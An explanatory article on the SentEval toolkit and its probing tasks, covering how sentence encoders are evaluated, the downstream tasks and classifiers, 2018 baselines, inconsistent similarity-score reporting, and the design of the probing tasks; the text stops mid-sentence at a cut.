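# SentEval and probing suites: how pretrained sentence encoders are tested and compared

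## Sentence encoders and the need for a common test

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, called a sentence embedding. Other programs use the embedding instead of the text, for example to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable or to find an old question on a help forum that matches a new one. SentEval is a toolkit for testing sentence encoders on a fixed set of tasks. Alexis Conneau and Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research published it in March 2018. Two months later, Conneau and four colleagues added ten probing tasks, which are small classification problems that test which linguistic facts, such as the tense of the main verb, a program can recover from an embedding.

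### Word vectors, embeddings and pretraining

The building block of a sentence encoder is the word vector. A program processes a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, commonly 300 of them, so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are three collections of word vectors that researchers in this field often use.

The cheapest way to get from words to a sentence is to average. Suppose each word vector had only two entries, with *dogs* = (0.9, 0.1), *chase* = (0.2, 0.7) and *cats* = (0.7, 0.1). The embedding of "dogs chase cats" is then

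((0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3, (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3) = (0.6, 0.3).

"Cats chase dogs" has exactly the same embedding as "Dogs chase cats", since an average ignores word order. This is why the method is called a bag of vectors. Such embeddings still work surprisingly well. In June 2025, *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* described improved word vectors that beat a well-known transformer-based encoder on average across 56 datasets, with no component sensitive to word order.

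More elaborate encoders have their own parameters, which must be trained. Pretraining means training a model on a large, general body of data before anyone has decided what it will be used for. A later user can then fine-tune the encoder, adjusting all its parameters for a particular task, or freeze it, leaving the parameters unchanged and training only a small classifier on the embeddings.

Researchers hoped that a single frozen encoder would be "universal", meaning it would work for every task. Before 2015 most encoders learned from the labels of a single task, and Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) complained in *Skip-Thought Vectors* that the resulting embeddings suited only that task. Labelled data is also scarce, and Conneau and Kiela (2018) argued in *SentEval* that a pretrained encoder supplies knowledge of words and grammatical constructions that a small training set lacks. The precedent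 came from computer vision, where researchers trained a network once on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and reused its features for other tasks.

Encoding each sentence separately also saves computing time. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a model that takes two sentences at a time must process 49,995,000 pairs. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimated that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. With one embedding per sentence, the same search took about five seconds.

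The computer scientist Raymond Mooney did not share the hope and had objected that nobody can cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector.

### The encoders that recur

Kiros and colleagues trained their SkipThought encoder on 74 million sentences from 11,038 unpublished novels. The encoder turned each sentence into a vector, and two other networks were trained to reconstruct the preceding and following sentences from that vector alone. Training took about two weeks. The version usually cited represents each sentence with 4,800 numbers.

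In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) instead trained InferSent on a smaller, human-labelled dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each marked as entailment, contradiction or neither. The network processes each sentence in both directions, producing a vector for every word, and then keeps the largest value in each position across those vectors (max pooling). The result is a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

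Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, a transformer in which the vector for each word depends on all the words to its left and right. They pretrained it on unlabelled text and intended users to fine-tune it with one extra output layer. BERT produces a vector for each word but no ready-made sentence embedding. Reimers and Gurevych found that common workarounds, such as averaging BERT's output vectors, did worse than averaged GloVe vectors on tests of sentence similarity.

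Sentence-BERT addressed this problem by passing pairs of sentences through two copies of BERT with the same parameters and fine-tuning on inference data like InferSent's, so that sentences with similar meanings had vectors close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) gets a similar effect without labels. It runs each sentence through BERT twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the two embeddings differ slightly. Training pulls those two together and pushes the embeddings of other sentences away. A second version learns from entailment and contradiction pairs instead.

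Since about 2023, researchers have also taken embeddings from large language models that generate text. Such a model processes text from left to right, so only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole sentence. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common trick for frozen models, which is to put the sentence into a prompt that ends "means in one word:" and use the vector at the final position. Google's Gemini Embedding and Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding are language models fine-tuned to produce embeddings, which gives much better results but is much more expensive.

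### Useful for what, and what is in it?

Researchers can test whether an embedding is useful with a downstream task, an application-like problem such as classifying sentiment or deciding whether "A lot of dogs barking outside a row of shops" contradicts a sentence about people walking there. They train a classifier on the frozen embeddings, and its accuracy is some evidence of the embeddings' practical value.

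A score on a downstream task reveals very little about why an encoder does well. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, pointed out that when a system correctly labels a film review sentence as subjective, it is hard to tell how the system, or even a person, arrives at the label. They also cited an earlier finding that simply checking for negation words was enough for good accuracy on one inference dataset, so a high score there need not reflect any grasp of inference.

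Researchers can use probing tasks to test what information a program can read from a sentence embedding. Each task is a classification problem about one simple property of the sentence, with only the embedding as input. In the subject-number task, for example, the correct answer for "The hobbits waited patiently" is "plural". If a small classifier, called the probe, learns to answer correctly for sentences outside its training set, the embedding contains information about number in a form the probe can use.

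The two questions can have different answers, since an embedding that has lost the tense of the verb may still sort film reviews very well. In their slides for a 2018 conference presentation of the probing tasks, Conneau and his co-authors wrote that embeddings "need not be good on probing tasks", which serve to compare encoders and to show what they encode.

### Testing before 2018

The practice of freezing the encoder and testing it on many tasks goes back to SkipThought, where Kiros and colleagues presented it as a new setting. Their eight tasks were semantic relatedness, paraphrase detection, matching captions to images and five standard classification datasets. Many of the rival methods in their tables had results on just one task. They trained only linear models on top of the encoder, reasoning that a linear model tests the vectors rather than the design of the classifier and is easy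 for others to reproduce.

Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, compared sentence encoders systematically. They trained classifiers for six tasks and checked on two collections of sentence pairs whether cosine similarity agreed with human ratings. The best model depended on the kind of test. SkipThought came first on three of the six classification tasks, but on the 2014 similarity data its correlation with human ratings was below 0.3, while adding up word vectors gave about 0.64. Averaged over the classification tasks, models that use word order scored 76.3 and models that ignore it scored 76.6.

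Hill and colleagues left open whether word order matters less to meaning than most people suppose or these tasks do not test for it. They also acknowledged the tests' weaknesses. Only one of the eight evaluations reported how well its human annotators agreed with each other.

By 2017, researchers had an informal list of tasks but no common way of running them. Conneau and Kiela wrote that "everyone uses their own evaluation pipeline", with different preprocessing, classifiers and settings. The complaint was fair, though slightly overstated, since Hill and colleagues had reused the procedure and code of the SkipThought paper.

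In caption retrieval, for example, a program must pick the right caption for an image. SkipThought put a correct caption first 33.8% of the time in the original setup. When Conneau and colleagues reran it for the InferSent paper with a newer image network and more training images, the figure rose to 37.9%, even though the sentence encoder had not changed. InferSent scored 42.4% in the new setup, a lead of 4.5 points. Against the old published number, the lead would have been 8.6 points, with nearly half of it due to the newer image network and extra training images.

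They did the extra work in that case, but for classification they, like most people, copied SkipThought's scores from Hill and colleagues into a table beside results from their own pipeline.

Baseline scores also varied between papers, enough to change whether SkipThought beat summed or averaged word vectors. On MR, a set of about 11,000 film review sentences, Hill and colleagues reported 76.5% for SkipThought and 73.6% for summed word vectors. The InferSent paper reported 78.7% for averaged GloVe vectors, which is higher than SkipThought's score. Much of the difference between the baselines probably comes from the word vectors, since Hill and colleagues trained theirs only on novels, while GloVe was trained on a much larger crawl of the web.

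Small datasets also made encoders harder to compare. The test set for paraphrase detection has 1,725 sentence pairs. At an accuracy of around 73%, the standard error from the choice of test pairs alone is about one percentage point. In Hill and colleagues' table, SkipThought scores 73.0% and a weighted word count scores 73.6%, a difference smaller than that standard error.

### What SentEval was meant to repair

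Conneau and Kiela wanted to make this research "fairer, less cumbersome and more centralized". Their toolkit provides a single set of tasks, scripts that download and prepare the datasets, and one pipeline whose settings are fixed except for those it tunes on validation data. The user has to write little more than one function, which takes a batch of sentences and returns their embeddings.

This reduces duplicated work and removes much of the accidental variation, provided users keep the same settings, because the toolkit also lets them choose a different classifier. Some variation remained even between the InferSent and SentEval papers, which came from the same laboratory and both used the toolkit. Averaged GloVe vectors score 78.7% on the film reviews in the InferSent paper and 77.4% in the SentEval paper, with the same type of classifier. This 1.3-point gap is not much smaller than the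 1.7 points by which InferSent leads SkipThought on that task in the SentEval paper.

For SentEval, Conneau and Kiela adopted the tasks that had grown up around SkipThought, because the community had more or less agreed on them. A common pipeline makes scores on these tasks comparable, but it cannot ensure that they measure the right thing. Two years earlier, Hill and colleagues had warned that the customary evaluations might all be "limited in the same way".

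### How SentEval became standard

Outside researchers began using SentEval immediately. In June 2018, Perone, Silveira and Paula tested eleven encoder variants on all the SentEval tasks and the ten probing tasks in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. They found that no encoder did consistently well, but averaged word vectors from ELMo, a new language model, beat InferSent-style encoders on many tasks. A year later, Reimers and Gurevych called SentEval "a popular toolkit" and used it to show that Sentence-BERT improved on InferSent by 2.1 points.

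Most later authors know SentEval in the form used by SimCSE, with seven sentence similarity datasets and seven downstream classification tasks, usually called "transfer tasks". In that paper, Gao and colleagues also reported an "incoherent evaluation issue" in the literature, three years after SentEval was released to standardize evaluation. The toolkit partly allows this because it prints two kinds of correlation and two kinds of average for similarity, and an author can report any of them.

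Researchers kept using the same fourteen datasets when they began to get sentence embeddings from large language models. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the one-word prompt, used the SentEval toolkit for all of them. *BeLLM* (2023) used the seven classification tasks with SentEval's default settings "for a fair comparison", and the same tasks appear in *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024), *Token Prepending* (2024), and *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025). The stated reason is nearly always that earlier papers did the same. That is a respectable reason, since a new method needs to be compared with earlier results, but it doesn't show that film reviews from 2005 are a good test of a model with seven billion parameters.

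By 2026 this half of SentEval was losing ground to MTEB, a much larger benchmark. Lin and colleagues tested on the seven similarity datasets and on MTEB. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) relies on 37 English MTEB tasks, although six of the nine similarity datasets among them were already in SentEval.

Researchers in 2026 still use the probing tasks, often to study the inside of a language model rather than to rank encoders. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) trains linear probes on the last-position vector from every layer of six language models to find where the models build up higher-order linguistic features. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses four of the tasks, with French and Chinese translations,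 and trains a two-layer network as the probe on the average of the vectors at all positions. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) compares a new encoder with averaged word vectors on eight of the ten tasks. It leaves out the other two because half their sentences are deliberately garbled, which could disrupt the parser that the encoder needs.

These choices are sensible for the studies' purposes, but the studies now share mostly the data. Accuracies from the first study cannot be compared directly with those from the second, because the vectors and the probes differ. Conneau and Kiela described much the same situation in 2018.

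## The downstream tasks and how SentEval scores them

To test an encoder with SentEval, a researcher writes one or two short Python functions. The optional one, `prepare`, first receives all the sentences of a task and can, for example, load the word vectors the task needs. The required one, `batcher`, receives a small batch of sentences and returns one embedding for each. It can compute the embeddings by any method and in any framework, whether by averaging word vectors or calling a large neural network.

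For four of the classification tasks, Facebook's SentEval code runs every sentence through `batcher` once, stacks the embeddings in a table with one row per sentence, and passes only that table and the correct labels to a classifier. The encoder therefore stays frozen while the classifier trains.

### Seventeen tasks, or eighteen

In the SentEval repository's README, Conneau and Kiela say there are 17 downstream tasks, but the table below has 18 rows. They most likely counted the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) once, although it has two rows, one for the two-label version and one for the five-label version. The task tables in their paper have only 13 rows, but the text adds the STS Benchmark and four more years of the STS similarity data, for a total of 18.

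| Task | What the program must do | Example | Training / test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | judge a film review sentence | "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one": negative | 11,000, cross-validated |
| CR | judge a product review sentence | "We tried it out christmas night and it worked great": positive | 4,000, cross-validated |
| SUBJ | tell opinion from fact | "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but doesn't need to": subjective | 10,000, cross-validated |
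| MPQA | judge the polarity of a phrase | "don't want": negative | 11,000, cross-validated |
| SST-2 | judge film reviews, two labels | a sentence praising Audrey Tautou's choice of roles: positive | 67,000 / 1,800 |
| SST-5 | judge film reviews, five grades | "nothing about this movie works": lowest grade | 8,500 / 2,200 |
| TREC | assign a question to one of six types | "What are the twin cities?": location | 6,000 / 500 |
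| SNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | a girl rides a carousel, so "The carousel is moving": entailment | 550,000 / 9,800 |
| SICK-E | the same, with simpler sentences | a man sits rubbing his eyes, but "There is no man sitting on a chair": contradiction | 4,500 / 4,900 |
| SICK-R, STS Benchmark | predict a human rating of relatedness | a man plays the guitar; a man opens a package of headphones: 1.6 out of 5 | 4,500 / 4,900 and 5,700 / 1,400 |
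| MRPC | decide whether two news sentences are paraphrases | two sentences on when doctors perform a procedure in pregnancy: paraphrase | 4,100 / 1,700 |
| STS 2012 to 2016 | match human similarity ratings without training | an ammonia leak kills 15, or "at least 15", in Shanghai: 4.6 out of 5 | none / 1,500 to 9,200 a year |
| COCO | match captions to photographs | people on horses riding through the beach | 567,000 / five sets of 1,000 images |

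Several of the tasks share data, so their scores are not fully independent. SICK-E and SICK-R use the same sentence pairs with different labels, and the STS Benchmark is a selection from the yearly STS data. SST takes its sentences from the same collection of film reviews as MR. An encoder that handles film reviews well gets credit for it three times, in MR and the two versions of SST, or four times if one counts SUBJ, which also consists of sentences about films.

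### Training the classifier

For the classification tasks, SentEval's standard classifier is logistic regression. It learns one weight for each entry of the embedding. For a task with two labels, it multiplies each entry *x* by its weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training also penalizes large weights with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in a small training set, but a penalty that is too strong keeps it from learning anything, so the toolkit tries several strengths.

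MR, CR, SUBJ and MPQA come without a fixed test set. For these tasks Facebook's validation code uses nested cross-validation, which with the recommended settings works as follows:

1. Split the sentences at random into ten parts with the same mix of labels, and set one part aside for testing.
2. Within the other nine parts, try four penalties (0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01). For each, run a second ten-fold cross-validation, and keep the penalty with the best average accuracy.
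3. Train a new classifier on all nine parts with that penalty, and measure its accuracy on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the ten parts and average the ten accuracies.

Each of the ten rounds needs 4 × 10 classifiers to choose the penalty and one more for the test, so a single score on MR takes 410 classifiers. The procedure is sound because no sentence influences the choice of penalty for its own test, and every sentence is tested once. With about 11,000 predictions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from the choice of sentences is roughly 0.4 percentage points. The code fixes the random split for each of these four tasks, whatever seed the user chooses, so every encoder gets the same ten parts.

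TREC and MRPC have a fixed test set, so SentEval cross-validates only on the training data. SST and SICK-E also have a fixed validation set, so SentEval doesn't need to split their training data. TREC scores are the noisiest of these tasks because the test set has only 500 questions. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

Conneau and Kiela asked users to keep the default settings if they wanted results comparable with the literature. They also offered a faster "prototyping" configuration with five folds instead of ten, which they expected to give slightly worse scores. Users can easily end up with the wrong configuration, because the code uses five folds if they don't specify a number, and the example script for bags of vectors comes with the prototyping settings filled in. Users can also switch the classifier to the scikit-learn library, which changes the range of penalties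 the toolkit searches.

The other classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer, which can respond to combinations of entries. The paper describes the hidden units as sigmoid, but the README gives tanh as the default. Conneau and Kiela found that the network helped the bags of vectors, which have 300 entries, but not InferSent or SkipThought, which have more than 4,000. On TREC, it raised the score of averaged GloVe vectors from 83.0 to 85.2, reducing InferSent's lead from 5.2 points to 3.0.

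Perone and colleagues reported a related complaint from the designers of another encoder, who thought it unfair to compare 300-number averages with 4,096-number embeddings. A logistic regression has one weight per entry, so a longer embedding also makes the classifier more flexible. The TREC result suggests that some of InferSent's advantage on that task comes from this flexibility, although 3 points of the advantage remain.

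### Two sentences at a time

Entailment and paraphrase tasks need features that describe a pair of sentences. Conneau and Kiela wrote that the classifier receives the two embeddings, *u* and *v*, their absolute difference |u − v|, and their entry-by-entry product u∗v.

Take the MRPC pair about pregnancy, whose first sentence is "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester." Suppose an encoder with only three entries gives u = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for that sentence and v = (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) for its partner. Then

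|u − v| = (0.1, 0.3, 0.0)

u∗v = (0.56, 0.04, 0.16).

The differences are small where the two embeddings agree, and the products are large where both embeddings have large entries of the same sign. Together with u and v, the differences and products make 12 numbers, or 16,384 for InferSent.

The code does not quite match this description. In the copy of SentEval that Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022) published with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*, only SNLI uses all four parts, while SICK-E, SICK-R and MRPC use only |u − v| and u∗v. This copy comes from the SimCSE repository. The README there lists two changes to SentEval, and neither concerns these features, so the two-part version is probably Conneau and Kiela's own.

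With the six remaining numbers, suppose the trained classifier has a weight of −4 for each difference, a weight of 2 for each product and a constant of 0.5. The sum is

0.5 − 4 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.0) + 2 × (0.56 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.42,

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60, and the classifier answers "paraphrase".

Leaving out u and v does no harm here, because paraphrase is symmetric and the six numbers stay the same when the sentences are swapped. Entailment, however, has a direction. If a girl is riding a carousel, the carousel is moving, but a moving carousel doesn't imply that a girl is riding it. A classifier given only |u − v| and u∗v must output the same label for both orders, so on SICK-E it lacks information that the task strictly requires. It can still score well if few pairs in the dataset depend on the order.

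For relatedness, SentEval turns each human rating into a probability distribution over the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The guitar pair's rating of 1.6 becomes 0.4 on the value 1 and 0.6 on the value 2, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. A small model learns to predict this distribution from the pair features, and SentEval reports how well the resulting ratings correlate with the human ones.

### Tests of cosine similarity, and captions

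The yearly STS tasks have no classifier. SentEval computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which for the two vectors above is

0.76 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.94,

and then measures how well the cosines of all the pairs correlate with the human ratings. Pearson correlation is highest when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order, so it is perfect whenever the pairs that people rate as more similar also have the higher cosines. Papers usually multiply both by 100.

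A trained model can ignore unhelpful entries, while the cosine uses every entry as it is. This can change which encoder scores higher. On STS 2014, SkipThought scored 31.4 in Conneau and Kiela's table and averaged GloVe vectors scored 54.6. On the STS Benchmark, where SentEval trains a model, SkipThought scored 72.1 and GloVe 64.7. Both tests use similar kinds of sentences, so SkipThought's embeddings evidently contain a good deal of information about similarity that the cosine doesn't capture.

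Cosine similarity also tends to reward shared words. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) tested five encoders on pairs of Wikipedia sentences that had nearly the same words but were not always paraphrases. Sentence-BERT gave the paraphrases an average cosine of 0.97 and the other pairs 0.96. All five encoders also failed a test that replaced one word with its antonym, such as changing "declined to comment" to "accepted to comment". The paper concludes that encoders can do well on SentEval without capturing basic properties of meaning. That is fair for cosine similarity, but the tests did not use a trained classifier, which may well be able to detect the antonym from the embedding.

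COCO is the odd one out, since it involves photographs. Each image comes with 2,048 numbers from a pretrained image network. SentEval learns two linear maps, one for captions and one for images, into a common space where it can compare them by cosine. Training requires each correct pair to beat the wrong ones by a margin of 0.2. If a correct caption has a cosine of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.6, the loss is

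max(0, 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.6) = 0.1,

and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2. The toolkit then reports how often the right caption or image comes first, in the top five or in the top ten.

### The 2018 baselines

Conneau and Kiela published baseline accuracies for nine tasks, along with the best results they knew of from systems with both the encoder and the classifier trained on each task.

| Task | GloVe average, logistic regression | GloVe average, one-layer network | fastText average, logistic regression | fastText average, one-layer network | SkipThought | InferSent | Best directly trained system |
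|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 77.4 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| CR | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| SUBJ | 91.2 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 95.5 |
| MPQA | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| SST-2 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| SST-5 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 45.1 | – | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| TREC | 83.0 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 96.1 |
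| MRPC | 72.7 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| SICK-E | 78.5 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 84.5 |

On MR, averaged GloVe vectors, the simplest baseline, score 5.7 points below the best directly trained system. Half the sentences are positive, so guessing gives 50%. The averaged vectors ignore word order, yet they cover 27.4 of the 33.1 points between guessing and the best system. MR therefore mostly tests whether the word vectors carry sentiment, which leaves little room for a more elaborate encoder to improve the score.

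The floor is higher on some other tasks. When Mahajan and colleagues tested an older encoder called Doc2Vec, it scored 49.8 on MR and 66.5 on MRPC. The second figure sounds respectable until one notices that about two thirds of the MRPC test pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier gets 66.5 by always answering "yes". On that scale, the distance from GloVe's 72.7 to InferSent's 76.2 is substantial, but all the frozen encoders are closer to the floor than to a perfect score. (Other floors, such as the scores of random encoders, need experiments of their own.)

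Encoders that need more compute do not always score higher. With fastText vectors and a one-layer network, a bag of vectors beats SkipThought on SST-2, MRPC and SICK-E. SkipThought beats InferSent on SUBJ and TREC, though the 0.2-point difference on TREC is one question out of 500.

InferSent's frozen encoder scored 86.3 on SICK-E, beating a system trained directly for the task. InferSent's own training helps explain this, because it used a large set of entailment pairs with the same three labels as SICK-E, which has only 4,500 training pairs. The other frozen encoders, which had no such training, scored between 78.5 and 80.2. The directly trained system was also an older one, from 2014. The result is therefore good evidence that a large dataset for one task helps with a small dataset for nearly the same task, but much weaker evidence for a universal encoder. The directly trained systems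 tied on CR and won on every other task in the table, by up to 7.7 points on TREC.

In the results that Gao and colleagues collected three years later, the best frozen encoder scored 88.5 on MR, 92.5 on CR and 93.3 on SST-2, well above the directly trained systems of 2018. But no encoder in their table matched those systems on MPQA, TREC or MRPC. The best MPQA result was 90.6, compared with InferSent's 90.2 in 2018. Many MPQA items are fragments like "don't want", and word vectors alone score nearly 88, so a better sentence encoder may have little to add.

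### Why published similarity scores disagree

Similarity scores are often not comparable from one paper to the next, whereas classification scores are at least the same kind of number. Gao and colleagues compared how nine earlier papers computed similarity scores and found that they differed in whether they trained a regression model, which correlation they reported, and how they combined the subsets of a year's data. They counted six different combinations of these choices among the nine papers.

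The last choice can change results a great deal. Each year of STS data consists of several subsets, such as headlines, forum posts and image descriptions. A researcher can compute a correlation for each subset and average them, weighting the subsets equally ("mean") or by their number of pairs ("wmean"). Another option is to pool all the pairs and compute one correlation ("all"). Conneau and Kiela's toolkit reported the two averages.

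Suppose, for example, that three headline pairs have human ratings of 0, 2 and 4 and cosines of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, while three forum pairs have ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and cosines of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The cosines rank the pairs correctly within each subset, so both Spearman correlations are 1, and so is their average. But in the pooled data every headline pair has a higher cosine than every forum pair, and the correlation drops to 0.2. Pooling therefore lowers the score of an encoder whose cosines run higher for one kind of text than for another.

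Gao and colleagues preferred pooling because real applications mix topics. That seems reasonable for a search program that must rank headlines and forum posts in one list. For a program that handles only one kind of text, the average is arguably the better guide.

They then recomputed published results both ways. One of the methods was BERT-whitening, which transforms BERT's embeddings so that they spread evenly in all directions. Its designers fitted the transformation either to general inference data or to the test sentences themselves, without their ratings. The averages over seven similarity datasets were:

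| | Pooled ("all") | Weighted average ("wmean") |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 74.85 | 73.55 |
| BERT-whitening, fitted to inference data | 66.28 | 67.59 |
| BERT-whitening, fitted to test sentences | 64.26 | 69.19 |

The choice even changes which of the two whitening variants scores higher. Fitting to the inference data beats fitting to the test sentences by 2.0 points when the pairs are pooled, but trails it by 1.6 points under averaging. On the 2012 data alone, the variant fitted to the test sentences scores 42.9 with pooling and 63.4 with averaging.

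The published comparison was even worse because the papers calculated their scores differently. Sentence-BERT reported a pooled score of 74.89, while BERT-whitening reported a weighted average of 69.21, a gap of 5.7 points. When both methods are scored the same way, the gap is 10.6 points with pooling and 4.4 with weighted averages. The paper on BERT-flow, a related method, said it followed Sentence-BERT's procedure, but Gao and colleagues found that it also used weighted averages.

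SimCSE's supervised version led Sentence-BERT and both whitening variants under either method, scoring 81.57 pooled and 80.41 as a weighted average. Gao and colleagues added pooling to their copy of SentEval and removed the trained regression from SICK-R and the STS Benchmark. Oh and colleagues built on that copy the following year. Scores computed this way are comparable with one another, but not with Conneau and Kiela's 2018 table. For example, InferSent's SICK-R score is 88.3 in Conneau and Kiela's paper, which used a trained model and Pearson correlation, but 65.65 in the SimCSE paper, which used raw cosines and Spearman correlation.

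## The ten probing tasks

Researchers were probing sentence embeddings two years before SentEval included probing tasks. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight trained classifiers on the vectors inside translation systems to test what the systems had learned about grammar. Two of their tasks, on the tense of the main verb and the order of the main phrases, are now in SentEval.

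In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed for simpler properties of a sentence, namely its length, its words and their order. They trained their probes on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the length task, the probe received only the sentence embedding and had to pick one of eight length ranges. In the word-content task, it also received the vector of a single word and had to decide whether the sentence contained that word. In the word-order task, it received the embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first.

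Averaged word vectors did better than one would expect. They scored between 45% and 65% on sentence length, depending on vector size, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common length range. On word order they reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though averaging discards word order.

A probe can learn to predict sentence length from averaged word vectors because the average tends to shrink as sentences get longer. The entries of word vectors are centered roughly on zero, so they partly cancel out when averaged. If the entries were independent and each had variance σ², the average over n words would have variance σ²/n, and the size (norm) of the embedding would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The embedding of a 20-word sentence would then have half the norm of a 5-word sentence's. Adi and colleagues observed this shrinkage in real embeddings. When they replaced every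 word with a random one, accuracy on length fell only slightly.

The word-order result mostly came from a weakness in the task. Withholding the sentence embedding and giving the probe only the two word vectors lowered accuracy by only about three points. Some words tend to come before others in English, so a probe can often predict the order of two words without any information about the sentence.

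Conneau and colleagues removed this weakness by giving the probe only one sentence embedding in each of the ten tasks. They also used much larger training sets than Shi, Padhi and Knight, whose data was only enough for logistic regression, and controlled for word cues and sentence length. Without the control for word cues, a probe could memorize that "waited" is labeled "past" and score well without learning anything general about tense.

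### The sentences

The sentences come from BookCorpus, the collection of novels on which Kiros and colleagues trained SkipThought. Bandy and Vincent (2021) found in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* that these are free e-books self-published on the website Smashwords. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books are unique. About 26% are romances, and 600 are in a separate category for vampire novels.

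The choice of source affects the tasks. Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval*, a redistributed version of the data, lists the word-content task's 1,000 target words, which include "werewolf", "fangs", "moonlight" and dozens of first names. The scores therefore measure how well encoders handle popular fiction and may not apply to news or legal text. The duplicate books could also put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Conneau and colleagues used a portion that other researchers had already preprocessed, which may have solved this problem.

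The tasks use only sentences of 5 to 28 words. Any grammatical labels come from the Stanford Parser, a program that tags each word's part of speech and divides the sentence into nested phrases. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. With a test set of that size, the standard error from the choice of sentences is at most half a percentage point, much less than on downstream tasks such as TREC. Hand-labelling all 1.2 million sentences would have been very expensive, but the automatic labels include the parser's mistakes.

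### The tasks and their controls

Two of the tasks test surface properties of the sentence, which a program could work out from the words without knowing any grammar. In SentLen, the probe must assign the sentence to one of six length ranges. Conneau and colleagues' talk slides give the example of a 21-word sentence about a "stupid wagon", which belongs in the 21–25 word range. SentLen needs no control for length because length is what it tests.

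The WC (word content) task uses the 1,000 words that rank between 2,000th and 3,000th in frequency, and sentences that each contain exactly one of them. The probe must identify that word. For "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something on her cocktail napkin", the answer is "wrote". Because the probe chooses from a fixed set of 1,000 words, it doesn't need a word vector as input, which Adi and colleagues had given theirs.

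The next three tasks are about syntax. A parser represents a sentence as a tree that branches into phrases, then smaller phrases and finally words. In TreeDepth, the probe must predict the number of levels on the longest path through this tree. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues selected sentences to make sure that depth did not correlate with length. One of their sentences has 17 words and five punctuation marks but a depth of only 5, because much of it is a list ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts"). They describe eight classes, with depths from 5 to 12, but the Hugging Face version lists only seven, from 5 to 11.

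TopConst (top constituents) classifies sentences by the sequence of phrases directly below the top of the tree. "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase ("Then"), a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The 19 most common sequences each have their own class, and all others share a twentieth. The paper describes no control for word cues here, and some classes are easy to recognize from a few words. For example, every sentence in the class of "How long before you leave us again?" contains a question word.

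In BShift (bigram shift), half of the sentences have two neighbouring words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" The probe must classify each sentence as intact or altered. The task does not control for how common the new word pairs are, so a program can detect some of the swaps by looking for rare pairs.

They called the other five tasks semantic, but admitted that the boundary with syntax is somewhat arbitrary. In Tense, the probe classifies the main verb as past or present. "The hobbits waited patiently" is past. In SubjNum (subject number), the same sentence is plural because of "hobbits". ObjNum concerns the direct object, so "Helen took a pen" would be singular. As a control in all three tasks, no word form is the target in both a training sentence and a test sentence. For example, if "hobbits" is the subject of a training sentence in SubjNum, it is never the subject of a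 test sentence.

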